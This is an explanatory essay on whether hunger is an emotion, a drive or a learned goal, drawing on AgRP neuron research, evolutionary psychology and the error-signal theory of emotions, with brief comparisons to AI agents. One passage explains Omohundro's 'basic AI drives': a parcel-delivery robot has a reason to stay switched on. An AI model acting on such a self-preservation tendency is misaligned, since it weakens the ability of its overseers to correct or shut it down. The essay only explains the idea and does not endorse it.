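# Is hunger an emotion? Innate drives, emotions and learned goals in people and AI systems

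## What drives, emotions and learned goals are, and how hunger works

A motive is anything that moves a person to act, such as hunger, the fear of death or the wish to earn money. A person can have all three at once. For example, a bicycle courier might have skipped lunch, be afraid that a lorry will kill her, and be working an extra shift because her rent is due. She wants to stop for a sandwich because she is hungry, keep to the side streets because she is afraid, and go straight to the next delivery because she needs the money.

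Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists classify motives in different ways. Almost everyone agrees that fear is an emotion and that wanting this week's wages is not. Hunger is harder to classify. Like fear, it is unpleasant, arises without a decision to have it, and can crowd out everything else, but the usual lists of emotions, which include anger, disgust and pride, leave it out. How we classify hunger also affects what we expect of other agents, including AI systems, which may have goals without anything resembling an appetite.

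### Three questions inside one word

Someone who says that hunger is an emotion might mean that nobody has to learn to be hungry, that a hungry person wants food for its own sake, whatever else it may be good for, or that hunger is a felt upheaval in the body, as fear is. The first claim is about where a motive comes from, the second is about what it is for, and the third is about what kind of state it is. A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

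Innate drives and learned goals differ in origin. An *innate drive* is a motive that evolution, or a machine's designer, has built in, so that some outcomes are rewarding without prior learning. Hunger is an innate drive, and babies feel it without being taught. A *learned goal* is one that a person acquires through experience, such as the wish for money. Fear is partly innate and partly learned. The racing heart and the urge to freeze or flee are innate, but much of what triggers them is learned. The courier, for example, had to learn that lorries are dangerous to cyclists and, as a child, that people die.

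An *instrumental goal* is one that a person pursues because it helps to achieve something else, while a *final goal* is one that a person pursues for its own sake. The courier's wages are an instrumental goal because she wants them to pay the rent, and she would go home if her landlord let her off this month's rent. An agent's purpose is easy to confuse with a biological function. Hunger keeps up the body's energy stores, and evolution favoured hungry animals for that reason, but the hungry courier's goal is to get a sandwich, and she may not even know that she has energy stores.

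States differ in several ways. A state can be felt, meaning that there is a conscious experience of it in addition to its effects on body and behaviour. It can be bodily, like a pounding heart. It can also be directed at something, as fear of a lorry is directed at the lorry. Fear usually has all three features. The courier's interest in her wages is directed at something, but she can work a whole shift for them without feeling anything about money.

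Knowing the answer to one question settles little about the others, as a few variants of the courier's motives make plain.

| Motive | Where it comes from | What it is for | What kind of state it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger for a sandwich | Innate | Final for the eater; also keeps up energy stores, whether or not she knows it | Felt and bodily; its direction at food is a matter of dispute |
| Fear of a passing lorry | Innate reaction, learned trigger | Getting away is final in the moment; it also keeps her alive | Felt, bodily, directed at a danger |
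| Staying alive in order to raise a child | Worked out from another goal | Instrumental | Directed; need not be felt or bodily |
| Wages for the rent | Learned | Instrumental | Directed; need not be felt or bodily |
| Money, for a miser | Learned | Final | Directed; often felt |

A learned goal can be final, meaning wanted for its own sake. A miser first wants money for what it buys, but later would rather go cold than spend it. An innate drive can serve a function its owner doesn't know about. *Drive States*, a teaching text on motivation by Bhatia and Loewenstein, gives an extreme example. A couple adrift at sea began to crave fish eyes, and learned only after their rescue that fish eyes are rich in vitamin C, which their bodies lacked. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one couple, and fish eyes are also full of water, which castaways crave because they are thirsty. But the general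 point doesn't depend on this story, since mice regulate their energy stores well without knowing they have any.

The word "drive" also has nearly opposite meanings in psychology and AI theory. In psychology, a drive is a built-in bodily motive. Bhatia and Loewenstein describe drive states as experiences that push organisms towards goals that generally help them survive and reproduce, and they include fear as well as hunger, thirst, sexual arousal and exhaustion. In AI theory, since Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, a drive has meant a tendency that almost any goal would produce in a capable agent. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels has a reason to stay switched on, even if its designers never gave it one, because it cannot deliver parcels when it is off. This kind of drive is an instrumental goal, so the robot would lose that reason if it no longer had the goal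 of delivering parcels. A human courier would still get hungry if she gave up all her plans.

### Homeostasis, valence, reward and learned value

*Homeostasis* is the process of keeping a bodily variable, such as temperature or stored energy, near a target level. Bhatia and Loewenstein compare it to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Engineers call the difference between the measured temperature and the setting an *error signal*. Much of the body's homeostasis happens without anyone noticing, but eating cannot, because somebody has to find the food. The body therefore relies on *valence*, which is how good or bad a state, thought or outcome registers as being for the agent. Going without food has negative valence, and eating when hungry has positive valence.

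*Reward* is a signal that makes the behaviour before it more likely in future. A person may feel it as pleasure, but the definition doesn't require that. *Learned value* is an agent's estimate, built from experience, of the reward that a thing or an action leads to. The courier's first bite at a new sandwich shop produces reward. By her tenth visit, the sign over the door has learned value, and she speeds up when she sees it. Learned value can differ from the reward she actually gets. If the shop changes hands and the sandwiches turn bad, the sign will still attract her until a few poor lunches lower her estimate.

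The bloggers who write as SlimeMoldTimeMold object to talk of reward because nothing is always rewarding. The first doughnut after a day's work is rewarding, but the tenth is closer to a punishment. In *Re SMTM*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that reward is a signal in the brain, not a property of doughnuts. Eating one while hungry and eating one while full are different events, so one can be rewarding without the other. That seems right, and it is compatible with *satiation*, in which a motive stops driving a person who has had enough of its object.

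### From an empty stomach to a hungry person

Much of what neuroscientists know about hunger concerns AgRP neurons, a small population of cells named after a protein they release (agouti-related peptide). They sit in the arcuate nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. When experimenters switch these cells on artificially, even a well-fed mouse eats. The review *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* reports that silencing or destroying them causes a profound loss of appetite.

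Hormones from several parts of the body act on the AgRP neurons. An empty stomach secretes ghrelin, which excites them. Ghrelin typically rises before a meal and falls after it. *Novel neural pathways targeted by GLP-1R agonists and bariatric surgery* describes recordings from living animals in which the neurons responded within about 30 seconds of a dose of ghrelin. After a meal the gut releases peptide YY, which quiets the neurons, as do fats, sugars and amino acids that experimenters put straight into the stomach. Fat cells release leptin, which also inhibits them. Gut hormones mostly govern the end of a single meal, while leptin and insulin track energy stores over the long run (Abdollahi, Adam and Al Musaimi, 2026, *Peptide Hormones in Appetite Regulation*). When the courier skips lunch, her ghrelin rises and her peptide YY stays low. If she went short of food for weeks and lost fat,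 her leptin would also fall and would inhibit the AgRP neurons less.

AgRP neurons counteract the neighbouring POMC neurons, which suppress appetite by releasing α-MSH. AgRP neurons inhibit the POMC neurons, and the AgRP protein blocks the receptor that α-MSH acts on.

This system only loosely resembles a thermostat for energy, because it also responds to predictions, which an ordinary thermostat does not. AgRP neurons become less active at signs that food is available, before the animal has eaten anything, and according to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* they stay less active only if feedback from the gut then confirms the meal. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) found in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* that predicting a coming fast can rapidly activate the cells before energy stores run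 low. Because the system has a mixture of inputs and outputs, and nothing in it corresponds neatly to a set point or an error signal, Byrnes calls it feedback control only in a broad sense. That is a difficulty for any theory on which hunger is simply an error signal.

Byrnes lists heat production, pain tolerance, conscious feeling and motivation among the things affected on the output side, but the evidence for these effects is uneven. A starving animal can save energy by burning less of it for warmth, though it gets colder. *Central circuits in control of energy expenditure* reports that artificially activating AgRP neurons reproduces the drop in energy use that fasting brings. But in the experiments in *Reciprocal activity of AgRP and POMC neurons governs coordinated control of feeding*, activating the cells made mice burn more carbohydrate and less fat without changing their total energy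 use. Those mice had food and ate more of it, however, and the energy used to digest the extra food may have masked a drop in energy use.

The link to conscious feeling is the least certain. Byrnes thinks that AgRP neurons contribute indirectly to the sensation of hunger. Using the need to urinate as his example, he describes such a system as having several separate outputs. One is a sensation, which probably arrives in the insular cortex, a region that handles signals from inside the body much as the visual cortex handles sight. Another is a motivational signal that makes the sensation unpleasant and its relief pleasant. A third holds attention, making it hard to think about anything else, and others produce involuntary reflexes. If he is right, feeling hungry and being motivated to eat are separate effects of a common cause. The sensation makes learning easier because it gives the motivation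 something to attach to, but an agent could in principle have an appetite without feeling anything.

The evidence has advanced most on motivation. Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into the nucleus accumbens when an animal meets something rewarding. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, switched on the AgRP neurons of mice and measured that dopamine. This did not raise the average dopamine level when the mice had nothing to respond to, but it sharply increased the dopamine response to food. It did not increase the response to a plastic tube, and it reduced the response to cocaine. In adult mice, AgRP neurons do not connect directly to these dopamine neurons. They act through neurons in another part of the hypothalamus and reduce the inhibition of the dopamine neurons, which received inhibitory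 inputs about half as often as in control mice (0.62 times a second, compared with 1.32).

The boost affected how much the mice ate. When the team shut off the dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, the mice ate less over the following half hour. Shutting them off from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference. When the team shut them off only as a mouse neared the food, the mice approached as often as before but ate less.

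The mice's hunger in these experiments was innate, but they had to learn that a new food was worth wanting. Even with their AgRP neurons switched on, they had only a modest dopamine response when they first encountered chocolate-flavoured pellets. The response became much larger once they knew the pellets.

Bacharach and colleagues also clear up an apparent contradiction. Mice find the stimulation of AgRP neurons aversive when no food is available, which suggests that they eat to stop an unpleasant feeling. Yet *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes mice that came to prefer foods they had eaten after these neurons were stimulated, as if the stimulation had added something good. Both can be true if hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding.

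### Hunger against thirst, pain and fear

Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink, a problem later known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested it in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. They deprived the mice of food and water and held their heads still in front of two spouts. The spout a mouse licked first determined whether it got food or water. The mice took food many times in a row, switched abruptly to water, and later switched back, rather than serving the more urgent need at each moment. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 percent of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the levels of hunger and thirst did. The researchers could also predict the next choice from brain activity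 in the second before the smell that signaled each reward. In their mathematical model, the brain stays in a state favoring one need until random fluctuations move it to the other, and a stronger need makes the matching choice more likely but not certain.

Whether hunger suppresses pain depends on the kind of pain. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes work that Nicholas Betley's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2018. Hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw than fed mice did, but reacted no differently to brief heat or pressure. Activating about 300 AgRP neurons that project to the parabrachial nucleus, a region that processes pain signals, almost eliminated the lasting pain from inflammation. Acute pain, however, suppressed hunger. Betley's explanation is that an animal whose injury takes months to heal still has to leave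 its nest.

The evidence in people is limited. Wright, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, gave 14 volunteers painful laser pulses, once after an overnight fast and once after a large breakfast. The volunteers rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but only at first. Laser pulses cause brief pain, which hunger did not reduce in the mice, so the two results do not fully agree. Experiments on flies suggest that the effect of hunger also depends on whether there is anything to gain. Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, found that starved flies tolerated electric shocks only when they could smell food.

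Fear can override hunger, at least for a while. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026) trained mice to associate a tone with a foot shock, kept them without food for 24 hours, and played the tone just as they took their first bite. The mice froze and delayed eating, but the freezing wore off within about three minutes. When the team silenced the POMC neurons, which normally curb appetite, the mice froze less and went back to the food sooner. That test used only five mice in each group.

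Strong hunger can also override fear. Mice whose AgRP neurons are active enough will look for food despite a predator's scent, according to unpublished results that Betley described to The Transmitter, and in an earlier study mice approached a live rat to get food. This may be partly because AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, which weakens anxiety signals in a brain region that regulates emotional responses. Betley suspects that hunger filters out only latent threats, such as a leftover smell, and not immediate ones. If so, the courier would still swerve to avoid a lorry however hungry she was, but she would take a dangerous short cut to the sandwich shop.

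Anatomy doesn't seem to sort motives neatly into drives and emotions. Cells that curb appetite also take part in freezing, and cells that cause hunger also dampen anxiety. Whether hunger is an emotion therefore depends at least partly on what we mean by "emotion."

### Why "emotion" has no agreed definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. Her fear includes an evaluation of the bear as dangerous, a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee and a narrowing of attention. Theorists mostly accept this list but disagree about which items make the episode an emotion. Some say the feeling, others the evaluation or the motivation, and every answer faces counterexamples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that joy at winning a race need not make the winner do anything, which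 counts against the view that emotions are motives, and that people can fear things they judge to be harmless, which counts against the view that emotions are judgements.

Emotion is hard to define partly because the everyday word covers such different states. People use it for brief anger and for grief that lasts years, and for surprise, which has a recognisable facial expression, as well as regret, which doesn't. They disagree about whether boredom counts. A definition that follows this usage closely may group together states with so little in common that there is nothing general to discover about them, while one that suits laboratory research may exclude states that everyone calls emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the field has no clear guidelines for trading off fit with everyday usage against usefulness for research.

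Like the hiker's fear, hunger involves an unpleasant feeling, changes in the body, a tendency to act and a hold on attention. But it has little or no facial expression, and it isn't clear that being hungry involves evaluating anything. Theorists who treat feeling as the most important part of an emotion will tend to count hunger as one, while those who require an evaluation have a reason to exclude it.

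## The view that hunger is an emotion

Some researchers and writers count hunger as an emotion, but for different reasons. Evolutionary psychologists do so because of how hunger affects the rest of the mind, and physiologists because it combines a sensation with an urge. SlimeMoldTimeMold, bloggers who object to talk of reward, do so because it resembles a thermostat's error signal. Each argument depends on its own definition of "emotion", so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

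### Hunger as a program that coordinates other programs

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs. Each program evolved to do one job, such as recognising faces, finding food or managing sleep, and they would interfere with each other if they all ran at once. An animal that falls asleep while a lion is stalking it is less likely to survive and reproduce, so evolution favoured animals in which signs of a lion shut down the programs for sleep. Cosmides and Tooby define an emotion as a higher-level program that coordinates the others. When it detects a certain kind of situation, it switches some of them on, switches others off and adjusts the rest.

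Cosmides and Tooby's main example is the fear of being stalked. Suppose a woman walking alone at night hears a rustle. Her hearing becomes more sensitive, which makes her more likely to detect a real threat but also to be startled by a cat. Safety matters more to her than anything else, and she stops noticing that she is hungry. She starts to see doorways as hiding places, tries to remember where other people are, and gets ready to run or freeze. They identify fear with this whole reorganisation, rather than with her pounding heart or her judgement that she is in danger. They don't require her to feel afraid, since people often behave as if they were having an emotion while denying that they feel it.

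Hunger fits this definition easily. Cosmides and Tooby list being short of food among the situations that human ancestors faced repeatedly, alongside being chased by a predator and losing a spouse. Low blood sugar is the cue for hunger, which then makes the difference between food and everything else more noticeable. Hunger also has to be coordinated with other states. A person can be hungry and bored at the same time, but cannot sensibly eat while escaping from a predator.

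In a footnote, they add that they see no principled reason to separate drives from other emotion programs. They suspect the separation comes from an outdated view of natural selection, in which hunger and thirst serve survival while other motives serve purposes such as finding a mate. Survival has no special status in evolution, because it matters only so far as it helps an animal's genes spread. This is a good reason not to base the distinction on survival, but drives and emotions could still be distinguished in other ways, such as by whether a state responds to the body or to something outside it.

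Cosmides and Tooby also argue that hunger can be an emotion even though it has no facial expression. In their view, automatic expressions evolved only for states that were usually beneficial to reveal. Fear has one because a frightened face warns relatives and may bring help. Jealousy, guilt and boredom have no distinctive facial expression but are still counted as emotions. Researchers may have concentrated on the emotions with expressions because those are easy to see.

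The definition covers much more than hunger. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that nausea, sexual arousal, confusion, the listlessness of illness and even coma may be emotions. They argue that coma is a mode that stops a badly injured animal from moving and making its injuries worse. If coma is an emotion, calling hunger an emotion means only that it is an evolved state that reorganises much of the mind and body, which many people who call hunger a drive would accept.

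Al-Shawaf (2016), in *The evolutionary psychology of hunger*, is more cautious, proposing only that treating hunger as a coordinating mechanism may be a useful way to generate hypotheses. He notes that researchers usually class hunger as a motive or drive. He also mentions the claim that no principled line separates drives from emotions, but doesn't base his proposal on it. The psychologist Michael McCullough goes further in *Hunger*. He reasons that if emotions are mechanisms that coordinate mind and body to solve a problem of survival or reproduction, and hunger is such a mechanism, then hunger is an emotion. He thinks this view puts evolutionary psychologists in a minority among emotion researchers.

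McCullough's inference works only if every mechanism of this kind is an emotion. If every emotion is such a mechanism but some such mechanisms are not emotions, hunger could be one of the exceptions. Cosmides and Tooby do intend the stronger claim, because they offer coordination as a definition of emotion. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim, that every emotion is a mechanism of this kind, can agree with everything Al-Shawaf writes about hunger and still call it a drive.

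### What hunger changes in people

Al-Shawaf asks what a well-designed mechanism for getting food would do to each part of the mind, then looks for signs of those effects. Some of his predictions already had supporting evidence.

He expected hunger to make food smell better, but not other things. He cited a 1973 experiment by Duclaux, Feisthauer and Cabanac, in which people who were short of food found only food odours more pleasant. He also expected hunger to sharpen the sense of smell. Researchers had shown this in rodents, fruit flies and roundworms, but he regarded it as a hypothesis to test in people.

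His prediction about disgust is more interesting, because he expects hunger to weaken disgust at food but not other kinds of disgust. A person deciding whether to eat meat that may have spoiled can make two mistakes. She can eat it and fall ill, or refuse it and go without food that was safe. The closer she is to starving, the more harmful the second mistake is, so her standards should drop. Her disgust at an open sore should not change, because touching one wouldn't feed her. Al-Shawaf reports that Hoefling and colleagues found this pattern in 2009.

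Later researchers have been less confident that hunger reduces disgust. According to *Examining the effect of hunger on responses to pathogen cues* (2021), there is little evidence that going without food changes how people respond to signs of infection. McCullough mentions a study in which hungry Dutch students were more willing to eat unfamiliar foods such as fried snake, crocodile and durian, a fruit that smells of sewage. That fits the idea that hunger lowers people's standards, but someone willing to try unfamiliar foods can still be disgusted by mould.

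The most striking result concerns memory. Al-Shawaf argues that the effects of hunger should disappear soon after a meal, because the problem they help solve is gone. In a brain-imaging study by Morris and Dolan, hungry people remembered pictures of food better than other pictures, by more than 20 percent. The participants then ate until they were full. In the roughly 20 minutes between the scans before and after the meal, the advantage disappeared in all ten of them. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result carries some weight because all ten changed in the same way.

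Many of the other predictions had little or no direct evidence. Al-Shawaf suggests that hungry people may get worse at solving most problems but better at working out how to get food. They may also hear other people eating more readily, and remember more easily who shares food and who is stingy. He also expects the effects of hunger to wear off in order of urgency after a meal, with attention to rivals and predators recovering first and memories of chores later.

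There are two reasons to be cautious about the successful predictions. The studies of smell, memory and disgust date from 1973, 2001 and 2009, so Al-Shawaf knew the results when he wrote his predictions. The effects may also be less reliable than they look, since researchers tried and failed to repeat a well-known finding that pictures of food capture people's attention more when they are hungry.

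Newer work suggests that hunger may have fairly narrow effects. *New publication in Scientific Reports* (Turhan, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which hunger drew people's attention towards tasty food but made them neither more impatient nor more selfish. This fits the idea that hunger is a mechanism built for one problem, but is harder to reconcile with Al-Shawaf's expectation that hunger makes people less concerned with things such as status and mating. However, he expects this effect to grow as hunger does, and laboratory volunteers are seldom close to starving.

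These experiments help show whether hunger does the coordinating that Cosmides and Tooby's definition of emotion requires. It seems to do some, though probably less than the full list of predictions suggests. The experiments cannot show that hunger is an emotion and not a drive, because people who consider it a drive can accept that drives alter perception, attention and memory.

### A sensation joined to an urge

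Conscious feeling, which Cosmides and Tooby leave out of their definition, is central to the physiological argument. The physiologist Derek Denton calls hunger a *primordial emotion*. In the definition quoted in Wikipedia's *Homeostatic emotion*, a primordial emotion is the subjective side of an instinct that keeps the body in balance. It consists of a specific sensation, which can become overpowering when severe, and a compelling intention to satisfy it by a particular act. The need for air is the clearest case, since a swimmer held under water feels a distinct sensation and intends only to breathe. Hunger for food builds more slowly but has both parts. Denton's list also includes thirst, pain and hunger for particular minerals.

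The neuroanatomist Bud Craig calls such states *homeostatic emotions*. Each combines a sensation with a motivation, which he locates in different regions of the brain. Signals about the condition of the body reach the back of the insula, which forms an image of all the body's needs. The front of the insula forms a second image that also draws on thought and reward, and Craig holds that this one is conscious. He places the motivation in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

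*The Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis, Homeostatic Satiety, and Compulsions* describes much the same division of labor. The insula identifies which need is pressing, so that a lack of water registers as thirst, and the cingulate cortex makes the need urgent. Damage to the cingulate cortex leaves people, monkeys and rats apathetic about correcting whatever is wrong with them. This supports the idea that knowing about a need and being motivated to meet it depend on different parts of the brain. But the apathy isn't specific to hunger or thirst, so it shows that the region matters for motivation in general, not that hunger is the same kind of state as fear.

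The strongest reason to call hunger an emotion is its resemblance to fear. If a feeling plus an urge is enough for an emotion, then hunger is one, and so are itching, tiredness and the need for air.

But it isn't clear how much the physiologists are claiming. *On the Hierarchical Organization of Oscillatory Assemblies* treats "primordial" and "homeostatic" emotions as the same class and contrasts them with the "classic" emotions. According to *Adaptive Homeostatic Strategies of Resilient Intrinsic Self-Regulation in Extremes (RISE)*, Craig also called pain a "homeostatic feeling", similar to hunger, thirst and itch. A reader could accept all of Craig's account of the anatomy and still conclude that hunger is a bodily feeling with an urge attached, which is roughly what many people mean by a drive. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* uses a scheme that goes back to the neuroscientist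 Jaak Panksepp, in which hunger and fear are both felt but belong to separate classes.

Lists of the primordial emotions also vary. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* quotes the biochemist Nick Lane, who includes fear and lust among Denton's primordial emotions. Including fear makes the argument much stronger, because it puts hunger in the same class as a state that everyone calls an emotion. If the class contains only thirst, pain and the hungers, "primordial emotion" could simply be a new name for bodily drives.

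Researchers also disagree about how much of hunger the emotion includes. Denton limits it to what a person experiences, but *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* proposes that an emotion also includes all the unconscious processes that come before a feeling. When a body short of food cuts its energy use, that change would be part of the emotion even though the person doesn't feel it. If a courier is too absorbed in her deliveries to notice that she is hungry, she has no primordial emotion yet by Denton's definition, but by the wider one most of the emotion is already under way.

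### Emotions as error signals

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series of posts by SlimeMoldTimeMold, begins with a thermostat, which runs the furnace until its error signal is zero. SlimeMoldTimeMold believe that the brain contains many such systems, which they call governors, and that each one drives behaviour that reduces its own error.

Thirst is their model case. The thirst governor tracks how concentrated the blood is, and its target in humans is about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. To find the error signal in a system like this, they look for what successful behaviour reduces to zero. Drinking brings blood concentration to its target, which is far from zero, but it makes thirst disappear, so thirst must be the error signal.

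SlimeMoldTimeMold apply the same reasoning to other states. Running away drives fear to zero, just as eating drives hunger to zero, so fear is the gap between the danger a person perceives and the danger she will accept. Shame is probably the error signal for low status. They argue that these signals are all of one type and should share a name, and they call them "emotions". They restrict the term to error signals that reach awareness and drive outward behaviour. The body also regulates the copper in its blood, but no emotion accompanies this because it requires no outward behaviour.

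Under this definition, feeling hot and feeling cold are separate emotions. Neurons can signal an error in only one direction when they make a comparison, so the brain needs a separate system for each. The need to urinate is also an emotion, but it has no opposite because a bladder can't be too empty.

SlimeMoldTimeMold estimate that hunger is a dozen or more different emotions, which most languages cover with one word because people deal with them all by eating. For example, a person needs both salt and calories, and can crave one while having plenty of the other. Desert mice get almost all their water from seeds, so if they could talk, they might have a single word for hunger and thirst.

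Evolutionary psychologists would count emotions differently. *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints* (Sznycer et al., 2017) considers whether fear of predators and fear for one's relationships are two emotions. It argues that if both threats configure attention, memory, goals and so on in the same way, it makes more sense to speak of one emotion with two triggers. By that standard, a lack of salt and a lack of calories produce two emotions only if they change the mind in different ways. SlimeMoldTimeMold counts them as two simply because they are errors in two different quantities.

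Their figure of a dozen is a guess, but evidence could correct it. If people have a separate hunger for a nutrient, they should crave foods that contain it when they run short. This is true of salt but seemingly not of vitamin C, because sailors with scurvy are not known to have craved lemons or cabbage. That also counts against the story of the castaways who craved fish eyes for their vitamin C. The evidence on iodine is uncertain. People in the Swiss mountains used to get goitre from a lack of it, which suggests that they did not crave foods that contain it, although perhaps nobody wrote their cravings down.

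Happiness is not an emotion on this view, because nobody acts to reduce happiness to zero. SlimeMoldTimeMold think a governor produces happiness when it corrects an error, and that large, quick corrections produce the most. A cold, tired and starving hiker who reaches a warm lodge is happier than someone who has sat by the fire all day. They suggest that happiness may help a person decide whether to continue what she is doing or try something new.

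Cosmides and Tooby give a fairly similar account of what joy is for. They think it is a response to an unexpectedly good outcome, and that it raises a person's estimate of whatever led to that outcome. But they classify joy as an emotion because it adjusts many other programs at once, whereas the other theory does not classify happiness as an emotion.

### Byrnes's objections

In *Re SMTM*, Steven Byrnes objects that happiness is plainly an emotion, and that hardly anyone would call needing to urinate an emotion, though most people would call it a feeling. He concludes that SlimeMoldTimeMold's new definition has almost no overlap with the everyday one. That is an exaggeration, since SlimeMoldTimeMold's list also includes fear, anger, disgust, shame and guilt. But the definition is certainly far from ordinary usage, because it counts the need to urinate as an emotion and excludes happiness.

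SlimeMoldTimeMold admit that calling hunger an emotion changes the word's meaning, but defend the change because science often gives old words new meanings. "Meteor" once covered anything high in the air, including rainbows. Before Copernicus, a planet was a light that wandered across the sky, so the sun and moon were planets and the earth was not. The word later came to mean a body that goes round the sun, which includes the earth. Calling the earth a planet must have sounded absurd at the time, much as calling hunger an emotion does now. They add that the word "emotion" isn't very old, as English speakers before the 1830s talked of passions and sentiments.

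SlimeMoldTimeMold is right that ordinary usage cannot settle a scientific question. But the new meaning of "planet" lasted because the bodies it grouped together turned out to behave alike. The new meaning of "emotion" needs similar evidence that hunger, fear and anger all work as error signals.

This is why Byrnes's point about anger is his most serious objection. It uses SlimeMoldTimeMold's own definition of emotion, so redefining the word doesn't answer it. Error signals are supposed to produce behaviour that reduces them, but angry people often think up further reasons to be angry. Sad people look for reasons to be sad, and anxious people brood on everything that could go wrong. If these states don't tend towards zero, then anger, sadness and anxiety aren't emotions under that definition, which already excludes happiness.

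A defender could reply that behaviour can increase an error temporarily before removing it. A hungry person who walks to a bakery gets hungrier as she smells the bread, and an angry person may need to dwell on an insult before she demands the apology that calms her down. This may explain some anger, but it doesn't explain well why someone still goes over an old quarrel years later with no intention of bringing it up. Hunger is also an imperfect example of the theory, since the brain's hunger circuits have no neat set point or error signal.

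Using a familiar word in a new sense can also lead readers to assume that the old meaning still applies. People who learned that the earth was a planet could not infer that it was a point of light in the night sky, because that was part of the old meaning of "planet". Similarly, even if hunger is an emotion in SlimeMoldTimeMold's sense, we would need separate evidence for each other way it might resemble grief or pride, such as depending on a judgement about how life is going.

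Byrnes uses "emotion", more or less, for innate reactions in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Hunger seems to qualify, since the best-known hunger neurons are in the hypothalamus. He also describes anxiety as having the same ingredients as the need to urinate, from the conscious feeling to the involuntary reflexes. He and SlimeMoldTimeMold disagree about whether such systems compute an error, but they agree that a bodily need and a state such as anxiety can have the same basic structure.

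### Whether wanting money would count

A definition of emotion that includes hunger might be too broad. The courier works an extra shift to pay her rent, and almost nobody calls that motive an emotion, so a useful test is whether the definition excludes it.

Cosmides and Tooby's definition excludes learned goals such as earning money. They expect an emotion program to evolve only for a situation that meets five conditions. The situation must have recurred among human ancestors, required many mental programs to work together, had a rich and reliable structure, and had recognisable cues, and mistakes in it must have greatly harmed ancestors' survival or reproduction. Earning money fails the first condition, because evolution is too slow to have adapted the mind to anything that came after hunting and gathering. The courier can still have emotions about money. She may be angry if her employer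 withholds her pay, since people have always had to deal with others who took what they had worked for, and she may feel joy at an unexpected bonus.

However, the exclusion is based on history, not on how the wish for money works now. A miser may notice every coin, remember every debt, sort his acquaintances into borrowers and lenders, and forget to eat. These are the kinds of changes Al-Shawaf looks for in hunger. To decide whether the miser's greed is an emotion, Cosmides and Tooby would have to know whether it runs on an older program, perhaps one for storing food or gaining status. If it does, greed for money could be an emotion with a modern trigger, like the fear of lorries.

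Denton and Craig exclude wages for a different reason. Unlike a lack of food or air, a lack of money has no bodily sensation of its own, and no single act satisfies it as eating satisfies hunger. The courier's stomach may tighten when she thinks about the rent, but it might do the same before an exam. An advantage of this test is that it is based on the state itself and not only on its history. But it shows only that wanting money is not a *homeostatic* emotion, since pride also fails the test and is still considered an emotion.

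SlimeMoldTimeMold treat paying for things as one way people serve their drives. They describe driving to a shop and buying a bottle of water as a very complicated response to thirst. They deny that the brain keeps any general measure of value, and say that each governor learns only how actions change its own error. The courier's hunger governor would favour the extra shift because wages buy food, and the governor that keeps her from getting cold would favour it because wages pay for heating, so neither needs a drive for money. SlimeMoldTimeMold also say that there is no drive to watch operas, partly because human ancestors had none to watch, and the same reasoning applies to wages.

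Yet SlimeMoldTimeMold's rule for finding error signals would also count a shortage of money as one. Suppose the courier needs £600 for the rent and has £540. She is aware of the £60 gap, it makes her work, and when she succeeds it falls to zero. She has a measurement, a target and an error, just as a thermostat does. The missing £60 doesn't count as an emotion only because SlimeMoldTimeMold also requires emotions to be biologically hard-wired. Like Cosmides and Tooby, they exclude money because of where the motive comes from.

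A definition based on needs has more trouble separating hunger from emotions. The online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* defines emotion as the activity of brain systems that evolution has shaped to guide an animal towards satisfying its needs. It notes that people don't usually think of hunger and thirst as emotions, but includes them because they play the same role and share many of the same brain circuits. Its list of needs also includes resources, meaning any material thing required for survival in the present environment, such as territory, nesting material, tools and money. Evolution may well have given people a general concern with resources that now extends to money. But then the courier's worry about her wages and her hunger are both signs of an unmet need, and the textbook's definition gives no clear reason to call only one of them an emotion.

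## The view that hunger is a drive or a desire and not an emotion

Other researchers think that hunger and fear differ enough to need separate names. Neuroscientists such as Jaak Panksepp and Antonio Damasio say that hunger comes from the condition of the body, while fear is a response to something that happens to the animal. Philosophers have paid more attention to how each state leads to action. Several deny that hunger is an emotion but disagree about whether it is a desire, something that shapes desires, or a command from the body.

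### Feelings that track the body

*The basic emotional circuits of mammalian brains* (Panksepp, 2011) sorts affects, meaning pleasant or unpleasant feelings, by their source. Sensory affects, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste, arise through taste, touch, smell and hearing. Homeostatic affects, such as hunger, thirst and the need for air, arise from receptors that measure the state of the body. Emotional affects arise from the same brain circuits that produce emotional behaviour and the bodily changes that go with it. A frightened rat's freezing, racing heart and feeling of fear would all come from one circuit, while its hunger begins with signals about its energy stores.

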